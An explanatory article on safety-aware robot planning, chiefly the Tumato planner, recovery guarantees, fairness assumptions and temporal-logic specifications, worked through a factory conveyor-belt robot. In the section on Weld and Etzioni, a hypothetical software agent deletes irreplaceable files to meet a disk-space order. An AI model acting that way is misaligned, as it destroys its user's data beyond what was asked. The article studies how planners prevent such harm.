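# Planning with guaranteed recovery from safety violations, and reporting when no recovery exists

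## What counts as a safety violation and as a recovery

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out which actions a system should take to reach a goal, usually before the system starts to act. A planner is a program that does this from a description of the system and its surroundings. A machine that shares a floor with people should also stay safe while it works toward its goal, so some statements about it should be true the whole time, for instance that no part of it runs where it could hurt somebody. Such a statement is a safety condition, and a violation is any moment when it is false, whatever the cause.

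A planner should never cause a safety violation. It should also ensure that whenever a violation does occur, the system has a recovery ready, meaning actions that make the violated condition true again. If no recovery exists, the planner can at least detect and report this, preferably before anyone switches the machine on.

### A robot with a conveyor belt

*Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) works through a case small enough to check by hand. A battery-powered robot carries workpieces between stations in a demonstration factory where people walk around. A conveyor belt on top of the robot loads workpieces at one station and unloads them at another. If the belt runs while the robot is travelling, workpieces can fall off.

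Four variables describe the robot:

- its location, which is the corridor, the charger, workstation 1 or workstation 2
- its battery, low or ok
- its load, loaded or free
- its belt, on or off

A state assigns one value to each variable, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states. The safety condition requires the belt to be off whenever the robot is in the corridor or at the charger. With two such locations, the belt running, two battery levels and two load values, 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8 states violate the condition. The other 24 satisfy it, including those where the belt runs at a workstation, as intended.

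A monitoring module computes these values from sensor readings, and every guarantee depends on those values being correct. If a belt is running while its variable is set to "off", the real system is breaking the rule, but the violation does not appear in the model.

Each action has a precondition and an effect. Stopping the belt requires that the belt is on, and afterwards it is off. The intended outcome of an action is its nominal effect. Driving to workstation 1 requires that the robot is in the corridor, and its nominal effect is that the robot arrives at the workstation. Some actions also have alternative effects, which are unintended but foreseeable to anyone who knows the factory. For example, another robot may be occupying workstation 1, in which case this one stays in the corridor. Receiving a workpiece has two alternative effects: an oddly shaped piece gets stuck and the belt keeps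 running with nothing loaded, or a heavy piece jams the belt. Three of the eight actions in the model have alternative effects.

*Acting with Nondeterministic Models* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, gives the usual notation, in which γ(s, a) is the set of all states that may follow when action a is taken in state s. For example, stopping the belt has one possible next state, and driving to workstation 1 has two. A transition is a step from s to any one state in this set.

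A classical plan is a fixed sequence of actions, and it can fail as soon as one action doesn't go as intended. A policy instead assigns actions to states. The system observes which state it is in, takes the action listed for that state, and observes again. A complete policy has an entry for every state considered possible, so this robot's has 32 entries, 8 of them for states in which the rule is already broken. In one published entry, the robot is in the corridor with a low battery, no load and the belt running, and the action is to stop the belt. With the same battery and load but the belt off, the action is to drive to the charger.

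Stopping the belt has only one possible effect and is available in all eight violating states, so every violation in this model has a guaranteed one-step recovery. Driving to workstation 1 restores safety only if the robot gets there. Vermaelen and Holvoet's rule also requires the belt to be off at the charger, so driving there would not restore safety, although they say it would. This mistake does not affect the policy, which a constraint solver computed, but it is some reason to leave such checks to a program.

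### Where violations come from

The simplest source of violations is an action by the system that has its intended result. For example, the robot breaks the safety rule if it delivers a workpiece at workstation 2 and then drives into the corridor while the belt is still running, even though every action worked. A planner prevents this by comparing γ(s, a) with the safety condition and ruling out every action that has a violating outcome. In the published policy, when the robot is at workstation 2 and the belt is running, it only stops the belt. It may not drive off at the same time, although the two actions use different hardware, because the order in which they will take effect is unknown.

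An unintended effect can also lead from a safe state to a violation. None does in the factory model, but Vermaelen and Holvoet give a second example where this happens. An agent moves on a five-by-five grid whose outer ring is unsafe (stairs, say, or a wall). Moving right normally takes it one cell to the right, but it may drift into the cell above or below the intended one. From the starting cell, all three outcomes are safe. If the agent has drifted upwards, however, a second move to the right could drift into the outer ring, so the planner has to forbid that move even though the intended cell is safe. Forbidding such moves leaves many cells with no permitted action.

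Violations can also result from exogenous events, which are changes in the world that the system did not cause and cannot prevent. For example, somebody pushes the robot out of workstation 2 while its belt is running, or leans on the switch. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes such events as causing transitions much as actions do, but beyond the decision maker's control. Removing actions from the planner's options does not help, because these events were never among them.

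The planner can have an entry ready for the state the robot is in after the shove. *Planning for Contingencies*, which presents an early planner called Cassandra, acknowledges that Cassandra cannot handle exogenous events because it writes branches only for circumstances it can predict. A set of rules with one rule for every situation can in theory handle such events, even if nobody foresaw how the situation would arise. The robot's entry for "corridor, belt on" is a rule of this kind, and it works the same after a shove or a leaned-on switch.

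The distinction between excluding violations and preparing for them is less sharp than it seems, because a modeller who can list the events in advance can include them in the outcomes of actions. In *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020) let the agent and its environment take turns, so that after each action, any set of events that do not interfere with one another may occur. In one of their examples, an underwater vehicle collects samples in an area that ships pass through, and a ship that moves onto the vehicle's cell destroys it. The vehicle can't stop the ship, but it can stay out of cells that a nearby ship is able to enter. The planner can therefore treat a foreseen event as another possible effect of an action, and rule out its consequences as it would those of any other effect.

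This has two limits. First, the number of outcomes of a single action can grow exponentially with the number of events; ten independent events allow up to 1,024 combinations. Second, some events can occur nearly anywhere. If a person can switch the belt on at any moment, the robot can stay safe only by never leaving the workstation. Preparation is the only option left for events like this and for all events missing from the model.

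### Guaranteed, possible, impossible

How much preparation can achieve depends on the state. Aminof, Nguyen and Rubin (2026), in *FONDANT*, sort states by whether a policy can reach a goal from them. With "the safety condition holds" as the goal, their definitions give three cases:

- A return to safety is guaranteed if there is a policy under which every possible course of events from the state reaches a safe one. Their term is "strong-winning".
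- A return is possible but not guaranteed if no policy achieves that, yet under some policy at least one course of events reaches a safe state. The state is "weak-winning" without being strong-winning.
- A return is impossible if no course of events under any policy gets there. The state is "losing".

*OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (2011) uses a power plant example that shows how much depends on what the environment may do. The plant has a reactor, four heat exchangers and four turbines. In a good state, at least one exchanger and one turbine work, the controller has shut off all broken units, output matches demand, and the valves of the working turbines are open. If all the exchangers or all the turbines fail, heat cannot escape and the reactor overheats. The controller cannot recover from this because broken units stay broken. In a bad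 state, at least one exchanger and one turbine still work, but some other requirement for a good state is not met.

If no more units break, one joint action by the plant's controllers is certain to take it from any bad state to a good one. But in the model, the environment can break any number of units at any time, including during the repair, so the same action may leave the plant in a bad state or destroy it. Recovery from the same bad state is then possible but not guaranteed.

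The uncertainty can also come from people. In *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023), a robot builds an arch of blocks near a human who can take it apart. No strategy guarantees the arch, so a standard method declares the task unrealizable and stops, even though the human may well leave the blocks alone. A goal's classification can also improve during execution. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes that a best-effort strategy will enforce the goal once a cooperative move by the environment has made it enforceable.

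*Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (2008) explains that the classical theory of games on graphs calls a state "losing" if the player has no guarantee of winning from it. The theory treats all strategies from such a state as equally good, even though a player who keeps trying may still win. For safety, the useful term is "unrecoverable", which describes a state from which no policy guarantees a return under the stated model and time limit, though the system may still return by luck.

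Whether a guaranteed recovery exists also depends on the time limit. If the factory robot's stop command is broken and it is at the charger with its belt running, it can drive to the corridor and then to workstation 2, where a running belt is allowed. The robot therefore has a guaranteed recovery if the limit is two steps, but not if it is one.

### Fair and unfair bad luck

Whether a recovery counts as guaranteed also depends on how one reads "every possible course of events". *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes plans that might succeed (weak), plans that are certain to succeed (strong) and plans that succeed by repeated trial and error (strong cyclic). According to *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021), strong planning treats uncertain outcomes as adversarial, as if an opponent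 picked them, while strong cyclic planning treats them as fair, meaning that no possible outcome of an action can be skipped forever.

The robot in the corridor with the belt running can illustrate all of this at once if a few things break. The breakdowns below are only an example and are not part of the published model.

| What still works | Adversarial outcomes | Fair outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All eight actions | Guaranteed in one step | Guaranteed in one step |
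| No stop command, workstation 2 closed | Possible | Guaranteed, but with no time limit |
| No stop command, both workstations closed | Impossible | Impossible |

In the middle row, the robot can only keep trying to enter workstation 1. An opponent would keep the workstation occupied forever, but under the fairness assumption it eventually becomes free.

In *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2019) point out that "fair" has two meanings in this literature. One is that every outcome has a nonzero, possibly unknown, probability. The other is that if the system takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each possible outcome also occurs infinitely often. The two meanings are interchangeable for goals of the form "eventually reach one of these states", such as returning to safety, but not for goals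 that constrain the whole course of events.

A fair guarantee amounts to recovery with probability one, but it sets no bound on the number of attempts, and the belt keeps running through all of them. The fairness assumption can also be false. Vermaelen and Holvoet mention an agent too weak to climb a hill. Trying again changes nothing, and the developer has to correct the model or the machine.

Their own planner combines the two readings. To make progress towards the goal, it assumes nominal effects and relies on repeated attempts eventually succeeding. For safety, it uses the adversarial reading and requires every outcome of every chosen action to be safe, however unlikely. A planner can also choose between the readings separately for each action. *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT* (2018) labels some actions as fair and others as unfair within one problem.

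### Dead ends

Chrpa and colleagues define a dead end as a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal by any means. The destroyed underwater vehicle is in a dead end. Dead ends and unrecoverable violations are not the same in general, but a failed power plant is in a state that counts as both, because the goal in that example includes the safety requirements.

A dead end and an unrecoverable violation can each occur without the other. If the robot in the bottom row of the table has a low battery, its current goal is to recharge. It can reach the charger and do so, but the belt runs the whole time, so the violation is permanent even though the robot is not in a dead end. If instead the motors fail while the robot is at workstation 1 with a workpiece on board, it is in a dead end because it can never deliver the piece, but it will never break the rule about the belt. A dead end is also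 the stronger condition, since it means that no course of events leads to the goal, whereas a violation is unrecoverable even if recovery is possible but not guaranteed.

The word "safe" is ambiguous in the same way. Chrpa and colleagues call a state safe if events alone cannot turn it into a dead end. In Nau's slides, a policy is safe if, from every state it may lead to, at least one path ends at a goal. A robot that drives its workpiece down the corridor while the belt is running, and reliably delivers it, follows a safe policy in Nau's sense.

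When Vermaelen and Holvoet's planner finds no actions that restore safety from a state, it reports that state to the user. How can a planner guarantee recovery from as many violations as possible? What should the system do in states where the planner can't guarantee recovery, and what should the people responsible be told about those states?

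## How a planner is told to restore a condition

A planner can guarantee recovery only if someone has specified, in a form a program can check, what it must restore and by when. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, made an early attempt at this for software agents that carry out orders on a person's computer. In one of their scenarios, an agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. To rule out such plans, Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint, dont-disturb and restore.

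### Leaving things alone and cleaning up afterwards

Under dont-disturb(C), no action in the plan may make C false if C was true at the start. Under restore(C), an action may make C false, but C has to be true again when the plan ends. An agent that searches old mail may uncompress the files, for example, as long as it compresses them again afterwards. Let W0 be the state at the start, W1 to Wn the states after each of the plan's n actions, and G the user's goal. The definitions are then:

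- dont-disturb(C): if C is true in W0, then C is true in every one of W1, …, Wn
- restore(C): if C is true in W0, then C is true in Wn, or G implies that C is false

The last clause means that a user who asks for an uncompressed file gets one. Dont-disturb has no such clause. It takes priority over the user's orders, which take priority over restore.

Both definitions start from W0, so the agent does not have to repair anything that was already wrong. For example, if C requires that others cannot read a user's files, but one file is readable to them at the start, the agent may leave it that way. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every constraint, so the constraints can never contradict one another and are easy to combine.

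However, restore covers only violations that the plan itself causes, which leaves a large gap in recovery. If somebody pushes the factory robot into the corridor with its belt running and planning starts from there, the safety condition is already false in W0, so restore requires nothing and the belt may keep running.

### Four repairs for a harmful action

To enforce dont-disturb, Weld and Etzioni's planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. In their example, the constraint is that every file must either exist on disk or be on tape. The agent, which is trying to free up disk space, considers the command `rm paper.tex`, which deletes a paper. The planner compares this effect with the constraint and works out when the two conflict, which is whenever the paper is not on tape. It then has four possible repairs:

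- It can disavow the harm if the effect was already true at the start. That fails here because the paper exists at the start.
- It can confront the harm if the effect occurs only under some condition, by making that condition false first. That fails too, because `rm` deletes the file unconditionally. It would work for a command that empties a folder, since the planner could move the paper out beforehand.
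- It can evade the harm by keeping the constraint true in some other way. Here it can copy the paper to tape before deleting it.
- It can refuse to add the action and look for another way to free up space.

The agent therefore has to archive the paper or leave it alone. If it can't archive anything and finds no other way to free up space, it has to turn down the order.

The check is fast. It takes O(ec) time, meaning that the time grows at most in proportion to e × c, where e is the number of elementary statements in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint. Deleting the paper has one relevant effect and the constraint has two statements, so two comparisons are enough. The time needed for the whole search is harder to predict. Each refusal leaves fewer options to explore, which may speed up planning, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or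 may never halt.

### Cleaning up in two phases

Restore constraints need a different method because they concern the state at the end of the plan. The planner first makes a plan for the user's goal that respects the dont-disturb constraints but ignores the restore constraints. It then checks the plan's actions for effects that make a restore condition false, adds a clean-up goal for each such condition that was true at the start, and extends the plan to achieve these goals. Cleaning can make a new mess, so the planner checks the added actions too. For example, if wiping a counter drops crumbs onto a clean floor, the planner may add a step to sweep the floor or catch the crumbs as they fall.

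If the planner runs out of ways to achieve a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next. Weld and Etzioni describe no step for reporting this to the user, who may learn of the mess only by coming across it. They also warn that the planner might not halt if a clean-up goal is unachievable, presumably because it can keep finding new ways to try.

The method can also leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided. Suppose actions Ax and Ay both achieve the user's goal, but only Ax makes a mess, which no action can clean up. The planner ignores tidiness in the first phase, so it may choose Ax, and the second phase then cannot succeed. The planner could go back and reconsider, but it might end up searching every possible way of achieving the goal.

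Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they investigated. They think this is partly because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible. A planner cannot rely on that in the power plant, where broken units stay broken.

A planner that minimises costs can take the mess into account while it is still choosing between Ax and Ay. Weld and Etzioni decided against optimising because the planner might have to examine every plan to find the best one. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) do optimise in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by translating the task of minimising negative side effects into a planning problem with costs. They define these side effects by how a plan affects the agency of other agents in the same environment.

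### Reacting to violations and preventing them

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the only cause of change in its world. They consider an extension in which each constraint also names the agents it applies to, so that a restore constraint for "everyone" would make the agent clean up after all the other agents. They see several problems with this. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy up while somebody is still working. It might also neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

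Agent programmers use a simpler device, the maintenance goal, which is a condition that an agent should keep true over time rather than achieve once. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) gives the example of a Mars robot that should keep its fuel above a certain level. With a reactive maintenance goal, the robot refuels after the level has dropped too low. With a proactive one, it acts early enough to prevent this. Duff, Harland and Thangarajah had already worked on both kinds in *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (2006). Yadav and Sardina reported that almost all platforms for agents that choose among prepared plans according to their beliefs and goals handled only reactive maintenance goals.

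A reactive maintenance goal covers the cases that restore misses, because it becomes active whenever the condition is false, whatever the cause and whether or not the condition held at the start. It can also make an agent program easier to verify. Yadav and Sardina's procedure for checking what agents can achieve takes exponential time in the number of agents and goals for ordinary goals, which agents drop once achieved, but polynomial time for reactive maintenance goals. This is probably because the current state determines which maintenance goals are active, whereas the procedure has to keep track of which ordinary goals the agents have already achieved.

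Safety requires both kinds of goal. A factory robot with only a reactive goal could repeatedly drive into the corridor while the belt is running and only then stop the belt. A robot with only a proactive goal would have no instructions after somebody pushed it into the corridor.

### Deadlines in a planning language

Neither kind of goal includes a deadline. The third version of PDDL, the standard language of the international planning competitions, added a way to express one. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, introduced constraints on the whole sequence of states that a plan produces. They let modellers put these constraints in the general description of a domain because some act as safety conditions that every plan must respect.

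Two of the constraints can express recovery:

- `(sometime-after p q)` means that whenever p is true in some state, q is true in that state or a later one.
- `(always-within t p q)` means the same, except that q has to become true no more than t later.

If p is "the safety condition is false" and q is "the safety condition is true", `(sometime-after p q)` requires every violation to end. A plan produces only finitely many states, so this is equivalent to requiring the last state to be safe: a safe last state ends all earlier violations, and no later state can end a violation in the last one. `sometime-after` resembles restore, but unlike restore, it also applies if the condition was false at the start, and the user's goal does not override it.

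`always-within` adds a deadline, t. In plans without durations, t counts "happenings", and simultaneous actions count as a single happening. With t = 1, the robot must stop its belt in the next happening.

A modeller can also declare a constraint to be a preference, with a penalty for violating it. The planner may then accept a violation if avoiding it would, for example, use too much fuel. PDDL3 records only whether a plan satisfied a preference, not how far it fell short, so a plan receives the same penalty whether it misses the recovery deadline once or ten times. Preferences may be acceptable for keeping trucks clean, but they are a poor way to specify safety.

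### Four formulas compared

PDDL3's constraints apply to the states that a single plan produces, but a robot that follows a policy may run indefinitely. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can describe endless sequences of states, or traces. Vermaelen and Holvoet use LTL in *LTL Semantics for Tumato* to explain what specifications for their planner, Tumato, mean. If b is the safety condition, then in LTL G b means b is true in every state from now on, X b means b is true in the next state, and F b means b is true now or at some later time.

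These operators give four candidates for the robot's requirement:

- G b: there is never a violation.
- GX b: the next state is always safe, so every state except possibly the first is safe.
- G(not b implies F b): every violation ends eventually.
- G(b or X b or … or Xᵏ b), where Xᵏ stands for k X's in a row: every violation ends within k steps, so there are never more than k unsafe states in a row.

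The traces in this table are made-up examples that show how the formulas differ.

| Trace | G b | GX b | Ends eventually | Ends within 2 steps | Ends within 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, then safe forever | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Safe, unsafe, unsafe, then safe forever | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Safe and unsafe in endless alternation | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Violations of 1, 2, 3, … steps, with a safe state after each | no | no | yes | no | no |

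G b is the right requirement for a plan that starts in a safe state and meets no outside disturbances. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studies this case and presents a planner that learns during its search which states necessarily lead to a violation. After a violation, though, G b can't guide the planner, because the trace has already failed and no later action can change that. A robot that then stops its belt satisfies G b no better than one that leaves it running.

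The eventual version does require a recovery, but the last trace in the table satisfies it even though each violation lasts longer than the one before. A fixed k rules that out by limiting the length of each violation, but it doesn't limit the number of violations. The alternating trace meets the strictest deadline in the table, although the robot is unsafe half the time.

### Separating the robot's actions from outside events

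The formulas also don't distinguish between what the robot does and what happens to it. Baral, Eiter and colleagues argue in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* that this makes even the eventual version too strict. Their example is a customer service agent that should keep an inbox empty. If requests arrive faster than the agent can answer them, the inbox may never be empty, however hard the agent works. Similarly, nobody would blame a cleaner for a dirty room if people keep using the room and sending the cleaner away. The formula is false in these cases, just as it is for an agent that never tries.

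It can also be true of an agent that does nothing to end violations. If a passer-by always switches the robot's belt off, every violation ends.

Baral and colleagues instead require the agent to restore the condition b within k steps if no outside event interferes during those steps. Standard temporal logic can express this if the model marks every state produced by an outside event as "interfered". Their formula requires that at every moment, either b or "interfered" is true within k steps, counting the present state.

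Taken literally, this gives the robot one step too many after a disturbance. The state right after the disturbance carries the marker and so satisfies the formula by itself, which means the k steps start only from the next state. Looking for the marker only in later states corrects this. For k = 1, the requirement is then G(b or X(b or interfered)), which means that whenever the current state is unsafe, the next one is either safe or the result of another disturbance. If somebody keeps switching the belt on, a robot satisfies this formula if it keeps switching the belt off, but not if it ignores the belt and drives to the charger.

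The first formula constrains only what follows an unsafe state, so a robot could still satisfy it while causing violations itself, as long as it ended each one in a single step. A second formula, G(b implies X(b or interfered)), rules this out by constraining what follows a safe state. Together, the two formulas are equivalent to GX(b or interfered), which requires every state after the first to be safe unless an outside event has produced it.

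Vermaelen and Holvoet read Tumato's safety rules as GX b, extended to all possible outcomes of the robot's actions. GX b permits a violation only in the first state. If the robot runs safely for an hour and somebody then pushes it into the corridor with the belt running, the trace violates GX b, even if the robot stops the belt at once. No policy can prevent such a push, so no policy can guarantee that GX b holds for everything that will happen on the factory floor.

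It can, however, be a guarantee about the effects of actions. For every state s and the action a that the policy lists for s, b must be true in every state in γ(s, a), the set of possible next states. Each disturbance then starts a new trace, beginning with the state the disturbance produces. The marker `interfered` in GX(b or interfered) achieves the same thing within a single trace.

Under this reading, every recovery must succeed in one step. GX b therefore rules out the two-step recovery from the charger to workstation 2 for the robot with the broken stop command, while the formula with k = 2 allows it. Vermaelen and Holvoet suggest that future work could let a system pass through less safe states on the way to full safety. They say this might help in highly constrained environments, but they want the trade-off examined carefully.

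## Planning that restores safety in the next step

Tumato, the planner that computed the factory robot's policy, requires every recovery to restore safety within one step. *Sound and complete reactive UAV behavior using constraint programming* (Tung Dinh, Cruz Torres and Holvoet, 2018) presented the first version, which was for unmanned aerial vehicles and assumed that every action has its intended effect. Vermaelen and Holvoet added alternative effects, a new kind of safety rule, and costs for choosing among recoveries. The extended planner is now called Tumato 2.0, after their longer 2024 article.

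### From specification to policy

The user writes a specification that lists the state variables and their possible values, the actions, the safety rules and the goals. Each action has preconditions, nominal effects, any alternative effects, a duration, and the resources it occupies, such as the motors. Any variable that an effect doesn't mention keeps its value.

Goals can depend on the state, and their order sets their priority. The factory robot has three goals. If its battery is low, it should charge. Otherwise, it should deliver its workpiece if it has one and fetch one if it doesn't. No action in the model drains the battery. Instead, the monitoring module sets the battery variable to "low", and the robot heads for the charger. The planner doesn't have to predict when this will happen because the policy also covers low-battery states.

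Tumato translates the specification into constraint satisfaction problems, one for each possible starting state. A constraint satisfaction problem consists of unknowns, the values each can take, and constraints on how those values combine. A program called a solver looks for values that meet all the constraints. In Tumato, the unknowns are the robot's actions at each step of a plan and the resulting states. The constraints come from the preconditions, effects, resources, safety rules and goals.

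Suppose the robot has just loaded a workpiece at workstation 1, its battery is fine and its belt is still running. One solution is this plan:

1. Stop the belt.
2. Drive to the corridor.
3. Drive to workstation 2.
4. Deliver the workpiece.

Tumato stores only the first step, as the policy's entry for the starting state. The other three steps show that the goal can be reached. Once the belt has stopped, the robot is in a different state, and the entry for that state comes from solving a different problem.

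The plans must not conflict with each other. If the plan for the corridor began with driving to workstation 2, and the plan for workstation 2 began with driving back, the robot would go back and forth forever, even though each plan would reach the goal if followed to the end. Vermaelen and Holvoet mention that Tumato adds constraints while it is solving to obtain plans that don't conflict, which is presumably how it avoids such loops.

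In their later work on Tumato's logic, Vermaelen and Holvoet argue that the policy eventually reaches its goal from every state. Suppose an endless run never reaches the goal. Of the states it visits again and again, take the one closest to the goal. The nominal effect of the action stored for that state leads to a state that is even closer, so the run can keep missing the goal only if the nominal effect never occurs. The fairness assumption rules that out. The argument requires every stored action to lead closer to the goal by the same measure of distance, which is why the plans must not conflict.

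The user also sets a maximum plan length, which is five steps for the factory robot. No starting state in this model needs more than four steps, so the limit doesn't affect whether a plan is found.

Tumato produces a policy only if every state has a solution. If any state has none, the specification is unrealizable, and Tumato reports that state to the user, as Vermaelen (2023) explains in *Safe Behavior Specification and Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems in Uncertain Environments*. Planners that replan whenever something unexpected happens can also run into an unrealizable specification, but their users find out only when the robot is already in trouble. Other researchers have built planners that look for the behaviour that breaks the rules least, which Tumato does not do.

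Tumato may also report a state for reasons other than an unrecoverable violation. The robot may be safe there but have no safe way to reach its goal, or its shortest plan may exceed the maximum length. For example, if the modeller omitted the charging action, Tumato would have no solution for any state with a low battery, even with the belt off and the robot parked.

### Rules about actions and rules about states

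The first version of Tumato had only reaction rules. A reaction rule requires or forbids an action whenever some condition holds in the current state. To keep the belt off in the corridor and at the charger, Vermaelen and Holvoet drafted three:

- If the robot is in the corridor or at the charger and the belt is on, it must stop the belt.
- If the robot is in either place and the belt is off, it must not receive or deliver a workpiece.
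- If the belt is on, the robot must not drive to the corridor, the charger or workstation 1.

These rules are easy to get wrong. The second has no effect in the current model, because the robot can only receive and deliver workpieces at workstations, but it is included in case somebody changes the model. The third includes workstation 1 because the robot may find it occupied and remain in the corridor, a possibility the modeller has to remember. It omits workstation 2 because the model assumes that driving there always works. If workstation 2 later turned out to have queues too, somebody would have to update both the action and the rule. The draft ends with the comment "And probably more rules".

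Vermaelen and Holvoet replaced all of this with one state rule, a condition on the states that actions lead to. For the factory robot, this rule is the safety condition about the belt.

Tumato works out for itself which actions this excludes. If effect(a, s) is the set of all possible effects of action a in state s, nominal and alternative, the test is:

allowed(a, s) ⇔ every effect in effect(a, s) leads to a state that satisfies all the state rules

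The solver applies this test at every step of every plan. The table shows the result for a robot in the corridor with its belt running.

| Action | Possible next states | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the belt | Corridor, belt off | Yes |
| Drive to workstation 1 | Workstation 1, belt on; or corridor, belt on | No |
| Drive to workstation 2 | Workstation 2, belt on | Yes |
| Drive to the charger | Charger, belt on | No |

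The last row is the drive that Vermaelen and Holvoet mistakenly counted as a recovery. At the charger with the belt running, stopping the belt is the only recovery, since driving to the corridor and charging both leave the belt on where it should be off. Their remark would have been correct for workstation 2. Their draft reaction rules also cover the charger, so they seem to have intended the rule itself.

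The test is the same whether or not the current state is safe. It keeps the robot from causing a violation in a safe state and forces it to end one in an unsafe state, so the test can require actions as well as forbid them.

Vermaelen and Holvoet left probabilities out of the test because they are hard to estimate for rare outcomes. They say that a developer with accurate probabilities would do better with a Markov decision process, which includes the probability of each outcome.

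Reaction rules are still useful because some requirements are about actions. For example, a robot that detects an obstacle should brake. Vermaelen and Holvoet claim that state rules reduce the number of rules by an order of magnitude. In the factory example, one rule replaces three, or perhaps a few more if each action gets its own rule, so the claim would have to rest on larger models.

### Several actions at once

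The robot can carry out actions at the same time if they need different resources. Driving uses the motors and stopping the belt uses the conveyor, so resource limits don't prevent the robot from doing both at once. Receiving a workpiece uses both the motors and the conveyor, because the motors have to hold the robot in place during the transfer.

When the robot takes several actions at once, Tumato assumes that one will take effect first and that it could be any of them. The robot then observes its new state and looks up what to do next. Tumato therefore treats each action's effects as a separate possible outcome, and every outcome has to be safe. This is why the robot may not drive out of workstation 2 while it is still stopping its belt. In the corridor with the belt running, the robot could stop the belt and drive to workstation 2 at the same time, because either action restores safety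 by itself.

Checking actions one by one can miss an unsafe combination. Suppose a hypothetical airlock has two doors that must never both be open. Both are closed, and a policy opens them at once. Opening either door alone is safe, so both actions pass the test. If the second door opens before the controller has registered the first and cancelled the other command, the rule is broken. Vermaelen and Holvoet's remedy for interfering actions is to give them a shared resource so that they can't run together. But the modeller has to notice the problem first, which state rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

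### Choosing among recoveries

In the corridor with the belt running, the robot has two recoveries. To choose between them, Tumato uses the durations in the specification: 1 for stopping the belt, 2 for driving to the corridor, 3 for receiving or delivering a workpiece, 10 for each of the other drives and 50 for charging. The solver picks the recovery with the shorter total duration, so the robot stops its belt, even when it is carrying a workpiece to workstation 2 and driving on would serve its goal better.

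Durations matter only in unsafe states. When the robot only has to stay safe, Vermaelen explains, the planner considers all safe sets of actions equally valid. A developer could also enter financial costs or risks instead of durations, and Tumato would minimise those.

An action without a specified duration gets the value 0. If a modeller forgot to enter the duration of driving to workstation 2, Tumato would prefer that drive to stopping the belt, and the belt would keep running during the whole drive. This policy would be worse but would still satisfy the safety rule, so Tumato would not report an error.

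A step has no fixed length, because an action can take any amount of time and the state rule applies to the state after the action. "Safe in the next step" could mean a fraction of a second for a belt that stops immediately, or a minute for a robot that has to cross the factory first. Anyone who needs a limit in seconds has to check separately how long the recoveries take.

### Computing time

Vermaelen and Holvoet timed the planner on two models, using a laptop-class processor (a 1.6 GHz dual-core Intel Core i5).

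| | Factory robot | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| States | 32 | 2,688 |
| Actions | 8 | 18 |
| Time | 2 to 3 seconds | about 75 seconds |
| Constraints, at the start and at most | 518 and 5,266 | 1,130 and 5,545 |
| Unknowns, at the start and at most | 823 and 8,487 | 1,787 and 8,911 |

The larger model has 84 times as many states but took only 25 to 38 times as long. The largest problems are about the same size in both models, which makes sense because each problem concerns a single starting state. Its size should depend more on the numbers of variables, actions and steps than on the number of other states.

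The main concern is the number of states, which doubles with every additional yes-or-no variable. Ten more such variables would turn 2,688 states into about 2.75 million, and at the same speed per state, the solving time would rise from 75 seconds to about 21 hours. This rough extrapolation from a preliminary experiment with two models is probably optimistic, because more variables also make each problem larger. Recoveries also add work, because the solver can stop at the first solution in a safe state but has to find the best one in an unsafe state. Vermaelen and Holvoet report that performance gets worse as the number of unsafe states or the maximum plan length grows.

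But all of this happens before the robot starts work, and many developers could accept a planner that runs overnight. While operating, the robot only has to look up its current state in a table, so it never has to wait for a plan during an emergency.

### Comparison with hand-written programs

Most developers write a robot's behaviour by hand instead of using a planner like this. They often write it as a finite state machine, which is a diagram of modes and the conditions for switching between them. *An empirical evaluation of a formal approach versus ad hoc implementations* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2025) compares implementations in Tumato with participants' own programs for planning a robot's behaviour. The participants had varying levels of experience in computer science. The criteria were usability, effectiveness, safety, robustness to uncertain outcomes, and how easily a developer could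 adapt, extend and scale up each solution. Vermaelen and Holvoet knew of no earlier study that used participants to evaluate a formal approach to safe and robust robot behaviour.

The Tumato paper reports that writing programs by hand gives developers some flexibility but none of the rigorous safety guarantees of formal methods. It concludes that Tumato is effective for developing safe autonomous systems, especially when the behaviour is complex.

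The finding about guarantees is not very surprising. A hand-written program, however well it works, has no proof unless somebody supplies one, whereas a Tumato policy satisfies its rules by construction. For someone choosing between the two, it matters more how often hand-written programs break the rules their developers meant to follow. Vermaelen and Holvoet are also evaluating a tool they developed themselves, so a replication by another group would be very valuable. And the guarantee covers only what is in the specification. If a developer doesn't know that heavy workpieces can jam the belt, that knowledge will be missing from a Tumato model just as it would be from a hand-written program.

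### A belt that sometimes fails to stop

In the factory model, the stop command always stops the belt. In the following variant, which is not part of the published model, the command has one alternative effect, which leaves the belt on.

This changes little at a workstation, where the belt is allowed to run. Both outcomes are safe, and the robot can repeat the command until the belt stops, then drive away. In the corridor, stopping the belt now fails the test because one possible outcome is still a violation. Driving to workstation 2 passes, so all four corridor states with the belt running still have a guaranteed recovery, although it takes ten times as long as the old one.

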